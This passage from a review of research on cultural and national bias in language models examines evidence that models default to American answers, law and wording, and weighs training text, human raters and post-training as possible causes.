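Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, compared English-speaking countries with one another. They asked 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 44 questions such as "What is the legal drinking age?" in 12 languages, without naming a country. For English, they listed the correct answers for the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. They then calculated:

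representation = country's share of the matches in the model's answers ÷ country's share expected from the list of correct answers

An answer that is right for several countries counts for all of them. A score above 1 means a country's answers come up more often than they would if the model treated the countries equally. In English, the United States was over-represented, while Australia, New Zealand and South Africa were under-represented.

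Population could explain much of this. Across languages, countries where more people speak the language tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.64 with the logarithm of the number of speakers), and the United States has far more English speakers than Australia. Some questions also favor American answers. Britain and Australia have no declaration of independence, for example, so an English question about when "the declaration of independence" was signed is likely to get the American answer.

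Numbers of speakers can't explain why American answers also appeared in other languages. In the 11 languages other than English, the models' responses included the American answer to 50% of the questions on average, compared with an expected 26%, since other countries sometimes share the American answer. Most of the excess did little harm. For example, when asked in Korean for the international phone code, one model gave Korea's, then added the American and Japanese ones. But in 6.5% of responses the American answer replaced the local one, as when a model answered a French question about "the constitution" with the date of the American one.

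Mor-Lan and colleagues didn't calculate the same excess for Britain, Germany or Japan. Models that tend to list several large countries would also mention these three more often than expected, so part of the American excess may not be specific to the United States.

### Los Angeles, London and Sydney

Models don't serve users in different places equally well, even when the prompt names the place. For *Place Matters* (2025), Curran, Sporne and colleagues turned 100 Reddit requests for legal advice into short scenarios about housing, work, family, and crime or traffic. They set each scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and asked three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to cite and summarize a relevant law. Two lawyers checked the summaries against the actual laws.

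| City | Summaries with any error | Summaries with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The researchers suggest that models know a law better when more people write about it online. The Sydney results fit this. The models made errors in 39% of answers about Australia's national employment law, but in all 32 answers about New South Wales tenancy law, which applies to far fewer people.

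Population alone doesn't explain the gap between Los Angeles and London, since England and Wales have more people than California. The way the law is organized may also matter. California puts most of the relevant rules into a few large codes, and the models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 78 for London. This would make American law easier to cite correctly even if the models had been trained on equal amounts of text about both legal systems. The scenarios also began as posts on one forum and may have suited American law better even after the researchers removed local terms such as "DMV".

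### Writing as an insider or an outsider

A story or an interview can have an American viewpoint even when it is set elsewhere. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) told five models to write interviews in which a reporter talks to local people in one of ten countries. The models were GPT-4o and small versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, all from 2024 or earlier. Another model judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider, who shares the local person's background, or an outsider, who asks to have basic customs explained.

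Averaged over the five models, the reporter sounded like an outsider in 11% of the interviews set in the United States, 36% in India, 47% in China, 61% in Mexico and Zambia, and 83% in Papua New Guinea. The words most typical of the American interviews included "inclusion" and "individualism", while those for China included "lantern" and "piety".

The models evidently lacked an insider's view of Zambia and Papua New Guinea, even though English is an official language in both. Having a Chinese developer didn't make much difference either. Qwen's reporter was an outsider in 45% of the Chinese interviews and 9% of the American ones.

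The sample included no other rich Western country, so the insider's viewpoint could be Western in general. A reporter in London or Berlin might have sounded just as much like an insider. Some of the outsider's tone may come from writing in English, because a journalist interviewing people in China for English-speaking readers has good reason to explain a festival that Chinese readers would know.

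### American settings, broader values

The evidence on wording and law points to the United States far more clearly than the surveys do. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. For example, a model trained on the writing of American Democrats would write "color", assume that its reader pays tax to the IRS, and answer questions on abortion much like a Briton or a Canadian.

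Changing the language of the prompt can test whether the two kinds of default go together. In Wang and Suresh's test, prompting in Chinese almost eliminated American law from the answers. When the models had to give one answer, 53% of their answers to Chinese prompts used China's rules. In the language experiments by Haslett and colleagues and by Vicario and colleagues, moral answers moved much less towards local opinion.

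So the country whose rules a model assumes is a poor guide to the values it expresses. The tests of wording and law also don't show whether models agree more with Americans than with Britons or Australians on moral questions. To find out, researchers would need open-ended tasks on subjects on which these publics differ, such as guns, religion and abortion, as well as British and Australian respondents to compare the answers with.

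## Training text and human raters as possible causes

Models use American English about as often as it appears in their training text, so that text could have given them American values too. The other common explanation is that the raters who judge models' answers are American. Counts partly support both explanations, because much of the English text comes from the United States, as do most of the raters in one well-documented group. But models don't agree most with the countries whose languages are most common in the training text, and post-training has moved them towards Western publics in general, not Americans in particular.

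### English text and American text

Where companies have disclosed the mix of languages in their training text, about 90% of it is English. Nayeem and Rafiei cite 92.65% for GPT-3, 89.7% for Llama 2 and nearly 90% for Claude 2, all models from 2023 or earlier. For GPT-4, OpenAI said only that most of the text was English. It also said it had mostly built and tested its safeguards in English and "with a US-centric point of view", as quoted in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024).

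None of these percentages shows how much of the text is American. That depends on two quantities:

American share of all text = English share of all text × American share of the English text

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated the second quantity for the English part of C4, a large collection of web pages used for pretraining. The researchers sampled 175,000 web addresses and looked up the country where each page was hosted. The table shows their percentages as approximate numbers of pages.

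| Country | Pages in the sample | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 89,800 | 51.3% |
| India | 3,100 | 1.7% |
| Philippines | 90 | 0.05% |
| Pakistan | 50 | 0.03% |
| Nigeria | 30 | 0.02% |

If GPT-3's English text had the same mix, about 48% of all its text would be American and another 45% would be English from elsewhere. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines have some of the world's largest English-speaking populations but supply almost none of these pages. A model trained almost entirely on English text could therefore still learn very little from text written by Nigerians.

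A later audit, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), sampled 100,000 web addresses from each of five collections. The United States hosted most of the pages, and other English-speaking countries hosted most of the rest, partly because the builders were looking for English text.

A server's location is only a rough guide to a writer's nationality, because a British newspaper can rent servers in Virginia. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020) points out that counting national web domains such as .ca instead undercounts the United States, where few sites use the national domain. Spelling gives a third estimate. In C4, about 75% of the spellings that Nayeem and Rafiei could classify were American, well above the 51% of pages on American servers. Some American pages must be hosted on foreign servers, or many people outside the United States must use American spelling.

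The people who compile training datasets are Western, while the English web pages are mainly American. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,800 datasets, most of which came from Europe and North America. Creators in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the material.

The country rankings show that models match Germans and the Dutch as closely as Americans. If models simply absorbed the average values of these pages' home countries, they should match Americans best, then Britons, Canadians and Australians. Training text could still explain the rankings if the people who write most of the English web are more secular and liberal than the average American, but a count of web pages can't test that.

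### More text in a language does not mean closer agreement

If agreement depended on the amount of text, models should also agree more with Russians than with the Dutch. *Apertus* lists language shares for FineWeb-2, a collection of non-English web pages. The table compares these shares with the agreement scores from *LLMs and Cultural Values*, which are for default answers to English prompts.

| Country | Share of FineWeb-2 documents in its main language | Agreement score |
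|---|---|---|
| Russia | 13.3% | 0.30 |
| China | 12.7% | 0.24 |
| Germany | 9.4% | 0.81 |
| Japan | 8.2% | 0.69 |
| Brazil | 4.2% | 0.35 |
| Netherlands | 2.9% | 0.81 |
| Egypt | 1.3% | 0.09 |

The two columns are effectively uncorrelated (about −0.02). There is more than four times as much Russian text as Dutch, yet the models agree far better with the Dutch. This is a rough check on seven countries, and the ten models in that study were trained on other mixtures of text. But it seems unlikely that a different mixture would contain enough extra Dutch to reverse the pattern.

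The languages that developers choose for post-training don't explain the skew either. Meta had tuned the Llama model in *LLMs and Cultural Values* for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese, yet its answers were closer to those of the Netherlands and Japan than to those of India and Brazil. Tuning a model to write good Hindi doesn't necessarily teach it Indian opinions, especially if the examples are translated from English.

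### Correlations with web content and wealth

Two studies did find that models do better on countries whose languages have more text online. Sukiennik and colleagues found that their deviation ratio, which measures how well ten models from 2024 or earlier imitate a country, correlated strongly with both web content and gross domestic product (GDP).

However, their figure for a country's web content is really the share of the web in its main language. The United States was the only country in the sample with English as its main language, so it got the credit for everything written in English, including by Britons and Indians. It was also far ahead of every other country on both measures, as the researchers acknowledge. A single extreme case can create a strong correlation by itself, as in this invented example:

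| Country | Share of web content | Deviation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.8 |
| B | 2% | 0.6 |
| C | 3% | 0.9 |
| D | 4% | 0.7 |
| United States | 50% | 2.0 |

Among countries A to D the correlation is exactly zero. Adding the United States raises it to 0.98.

Models imitate people in China poorly, and either a shortage of text or lower wealth could explain this. China has a small share of web content, and its income per person is well below the American or German level. Because its economy is huge, its low score reduced the correlation with GDP. That doesn't favour text over wealth, since GDP measures the size of an economy, not how rich its people are.

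Kazemi and colleagues included more languages that have little text online. They asked GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to answer 94 World Values Survey questions as a citizen of a given country, in that country's language, for 21 country-language pairs. The share of websites in each language accounted for 72% of the variation in GPT-4 Turbo's error rate and 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's. The error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least text as for those with the most.

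Their definition of an error may have exaggerated this difference. They counted an answer as wrong if it missed the population's average by at least half of that average. On a question asking people to rate how justifiable abortion is from 1 to 10, a model that answers 3 when the average is 2 counts as wrong, but a model that answers 5 when the average is 8 counts as right, although it missed by three times as much. On questions like this, the rule is much stricter for socially conservative countries, many of which are poorer and have less text online.

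Neither study can separate text from wealth, because richer populations put more text online. A standard formula gives the correlation between agreement and text after allowing for wealth:

adjusted correlation = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) ÷ √((1 − r₂²) × (1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between agreement and text, r₂ between agreement and wealth, and r₃ between text and wealth. If these are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, the correlation between agreement and text falls to 0.31 after adjusting for wealth. The correlation between agreement and wealth, adjusted for text, is also 0.31, so these figures don't support one explanation over the other. With 20 countries, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

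Both studies also used role-played answers, so they can't explain the models' default ones.

### Who the raters are

Developers have published much less about raters than about text. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, report that the raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. They add that most later datasets of human judgments came without such information about their raters. Anthropic's early dataset, HH-RLHF, also from 2022, was entirely in English and relied on crowdworkers.

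The most detailed recent figures come from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons between two model answers, made by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. The table shows where the raters for two kinds of task were located.

| Location | General tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 57.3% | 25.3% |
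| Britain | 16.9% | 3.4% |
| Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland | 15.0% | 7.6% |
| India | 2.8% | 19.9% |
| Philippines | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Egypt | Under 0.1% | 15.4% |
| Germany, France, the Netherlands and Sweden | Under 0.1% | 0.4% |

About 89% of the raters for general tasks were in the six main English-speaking countries, and almost none were in continental Europe. If models' values came directly from raters like these, the models should match Americans and Britons better than Germans. The raters for tasks in other languages were much more varied. China supplied 12.9% of them, South Korea 7.1%, and Germany, France and Italy 5.0% each.

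Raters of science and engineering answers also needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. An Egyptian engineer who rates code is not typical of Egyptians. But these figures describe one company's published dataset, and the raters for Claude, Gemini or current GPT models may be quite different.

### What raters can and can't pass on

A rater's nationality matters only if it affects the ratings. NVIDIA asked its raters to score answers on correctness, clarity, complexity, length and helpfulness, and to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice and anything unsafe or unethical. An Indian rater following these rules applies an American company's idea of a good answer and has few chances to express a view on a subject such as divorce.

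NVIDIA then removed some of the remaining disagreement when it processed the ratings. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). NVIDIA kept the three closest ratings and discarded the pair if even those differed by more than two points. If four raters give 2, 2, 3 and −2, NVIDIA drops the −2 and the second answer clearly wins. This is a sensible way to remove careless ratings, but it also removes the rating of a lone rater who disagrees for cultural reasons.

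Raters from different countries may not disagree much. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, ten per scenario, read everyday scenarios and chose the better of two actions. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders favoured actions showing a given trait at similar rates. Views on religion or abortion vary far more between countries, so this result may not apply to them.

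Raters can also choose only between the answers they see. If two answers both treat divorce as acceptable, a rater who disapproves of it cannot express that by choosing between them, wherever they live. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), models' default answers are so alike that ratings of them reveal little about how people's preferences differ. The researchers deliberately generated contrasting answers for their dataset, which includes Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi.

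Some datasets have no human raters. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 judged the answers in two widely used datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar. Models trained on those judgments could still inherit American preferences, but only through GPT-4.

### Agreement before and after post-training

Ryan and colleagues measured the effect of post-training by comparing nine models from 2023, all based on Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B. Some had only been pretrained, some had also been trained on example answers, and some had been trained further on judgments comparing answers.

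They used 245 survey questions that people had answered in seven countries: the United States, Germany, Australia, Brazil, China, Jordan and Nigeria. For each model, they subtracted its agreement score with the people of each other country from its score with Americans. The table shows this American lead for Llama 2 before and after post-training, in percentage points.

| Compared with | Before | After | Change |
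|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | +4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | +1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | +6.0 |

The American lead over Germany and Australia did not change significantly, and the other models followed similar trends. Post-training therefore moved these models towards Americans, Germans and Australians together. This is a Western shift, though 245 questions may be too few to detect a small additional shift towards the United States.

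Three of the four fully post-trained models learned from GPT-4's judgments, and only Llama 2 Chat learned from human judgments. The shift appeared in all four, so American raters working directly on each model can't fully explain it.

Part of the change may also be a side effect of models learning to answer more decisively. Before post-training, every model agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans. A model that hasn't learned to answer multiple-choice questions may spread its probability over all the options, and so resemble whichever country's public is most divided.

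Ryan and colleagues also examined the model that scored answers during the training of Starling, one of the four. They filled in different countries as answers to questions such as which country has the best flag, and this model scored the United States above 99.4% of other countries. Its ranking of 21 countries correlated at 0.93 with Americans' ratings in a 2017 Gallup poll. Yet Starling hardly picked up these preferences, and its opinions of countries stayed close to those of the Mistral model it came from. Biased judgments may have little effect on subjects that don't come up during post-training, which would leave pretraining as the main influence there.

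### English dialects

The effect on dialects was larger. Ryan and colleagues had models guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player describes the word and another tries to guess it. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian. After pretraining alone, the Mistral model guessed correctly about 8% of the time for all three groups. Training on example answers raised its accuracy by 29 percentage points for American players, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Training on judgments of which answer was better changed accuracy much less.

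So post-training helped everyone, but Americans most. This is a difference in understanding, not in values, and without British or Australian players, it is unclear whether the advantage was specifically American.

Nayeem and Rafiei's evidence on wording does separate American from British English. They took sentences that differed only in one American or British form and measured how easily models predicted each version. All ten models predicted the American version more easily. Five had only been pretrained, and the other five were their post-trained counterparts. The gap was larger after post-training in every pair. In the public datasets of preferences and safety judgments, 81% of the matched forms were American, compared with 76% across all the post-training data. Post-training therefore seems to reinforce specifically American wording, although comparing finished models can't prove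 that post-training caused the larger gap.

### Later comparisons

More recent work suggests that post-training also makes models' answers more uniform, especially for non-Western countries. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed Llama 3.1 70B through the post-training stages that turned it into Tulu 3, another open model. At each stage, the model answered six World Values Survey questions in the role of respondents from 12 countries. The main measure was:

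spread ratio = standard deviation of the model's answers ÷ standard deviation of people's answers

A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's do. The ratio was 1.22 after pretraining and 0.59 after the model had learned from example answers, and the later stages barely changed it. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. A gap also opened between WEIRD countries and the rest.

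Training on survey data didn't close that gap. Ziaei trained Tulu 3 on World Values Survey answers from all 12 countries, which raised accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9% but further reduced the spread of its answers. The model kept 70 to 87% of the human spread for WEIRD countries and 11% for Nigeria. It had learned the most common Nigerian answers and lost most of the disagreement among Nigerians. A much smaller Qwen model showed only a small gap at every stage, so a large gap isn't inevitable. Ziaei groups the WEIRD countries together, so the results can't separate the United States from the rest.

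Post-training also does not push every model in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after post-training on conflicts between a cultural norm and a person's own preference. Llama (American) moved furthest towards allowing the preference and Qwen (Chinese) moved slightly that way, while DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French) moved towards following the norm. This split is hard to explain by the developer's country or by anything common to all post-training.

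### Experiments that change the training

Comparing finished models can't isolate a cause, because their developers changed many things at once. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer ran an experiment that changed only which values the training rewarded (*What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, October 2026). They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of Hofstede's six dimensions. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end, for example individualism or collectivism.

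The models soon chose the rewarded side on nearly all new questions, even when they had leaned the other way before training. The effect extended to work and family, two subjects the researchers had left out of the training, and to answers in the models' own words. With more training, the models became worse at taking the opposite side when told to, and usually they could no longer identify which answer belonged to it.

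A one-sided signal can therefore change a model's default values quickly and broadly. The signal doesn't have to start out very one-sided, either. In the standard theory that Dierking and colleagues set out, training changes the odds of answer A over answer B like this:

new odds = old odds × exp(β × reward gap)

The reward gap is how much better A scores than B, and β is higher when training allows the model to move further from its starting point. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to choose A or B, and 55% of raters prefer A. The usual method of turning votes into rewards gives a gap of ln(55 ÷ 45), or about 0.20. After training, the model chooses A 55% of the time if β is 1, 88% if β is 10 and 99.8% if β is 30.

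A group of raters that is 57% American could thus produce a model that nearly always gives the answer Americans prefer, but only if Americans disagree with the other raters on questions that the training covers. The experiment varied the rewarded values directly rather than the raters' nationality, so it shows that post-training could cause a cultural skew, not that it caused the existing one.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) trained models on the same artificial preference data with different algorithms, and the models ended up with different values. Two companies could therefore hire the same raters and still produce models with different values if they used different algorithms.

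Training a model on one country's material may also fail to bring its answers closer to that country's. *Population Fidelity* (2026) trained models on German or Mexican cultural data and scored how faithfully they reproduced survey answers from many countries. German training improved 18 of 48 comparisons for Germany (37.5%) and 38.0% of those for other countries. Mexican training improved 18 of 48 for Mexico and 32.3% for other countries. Average scores fell slightly after both kinds of training, for the target country and for the others. Different data or longer training might work better.

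### Varying where English text comes from

*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) comes closest to separating the effects of English text from those of American text. The researchers trained small models from scratch on English-language news from Africa, America, Asia, Europe or all four. Each model learned from 41.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so only the origin of the text differed.

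Each single-continent model predicted new articles from its own continent better than articles from other continents. Where a text comes from therefore measurably affects a model, even when all the text is in English.

Labelling each article with its web address, country and continent also helped. The researchers asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and checked whether the model's preferences shifted correctly when the named country changed. In the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, they did so for 24.1% of pairs after training with the labels and 21.4% after training without them. A model trained on mostly American text might likewise have learned British facts but fail to use them because nothing in its training marked them as British.

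These tests covered local facts and the prediction of news, not values. The groups were also defined by continent, so the American group could include Canada, and the European group could combine British news with English-language news from elsewhere in Europe.

### The experiment that would separate the causes

None of these experiments separates American values from those of other English-speaking countries. A suitable one could extend the design of Mukherjee and colleagues. Researchers would train identical models on equal amounts of four kinds of text, matched for date, subject and type of publication:

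| Training text | What the comparison would isolate |
|---|---|
| American English | The starting point |
| British English | A change of nation, with the language held fixed |
| German text translated into English | A change from English-speaking to continental European writers, with the language held fixed |
| The same German text in the original | A change of language, with the writers held fixed |

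All four models would then need the same brief post-training, on examples that avoid moral subjects, so that they could answer a survey. The questions should be ones on which the publics differ: religion and abortion to separate Americans from Britons, and the death penalty to separate Britons from Germans. For the first two kinds of text, the result would be:

effect of American text = (US agreement − British agreement, after American text) − (US agreement − British agreement, after British text)

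If the first difference is 0.04 and the second is −0.03, the effect is 0.07, and American text makes models more American than British text does. If both are −0.03, the effect is zero, and the nationality of the writers makes no difference on these questions. Repeating each training run several times would show how much of the result is due to chance.

Testing the effect of raters requires a second set of models, all with the same pretraining. American, British and German raters would judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions, and the researchers would match the three groups for education and religion. Some pairs would have to take opposite sides on moral questions so that differences in the raters' values could affect their choices. Repeating the experiment with unmatched groups would show whether differences in education and religion matter more than nationality. To test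 the instructions, the researchers could keep the same raters and replace an American company's guidelines with ones written in Britain or Germany.

Cost is the main obstacle, because models as small as those of Mukherjee and colleagues might not answer value questions coherently, and training larger ones from scratch is expensive. Continuing to pretrain an existing model would be cheaper, but that model would already have learned from mostly English, largely American text.
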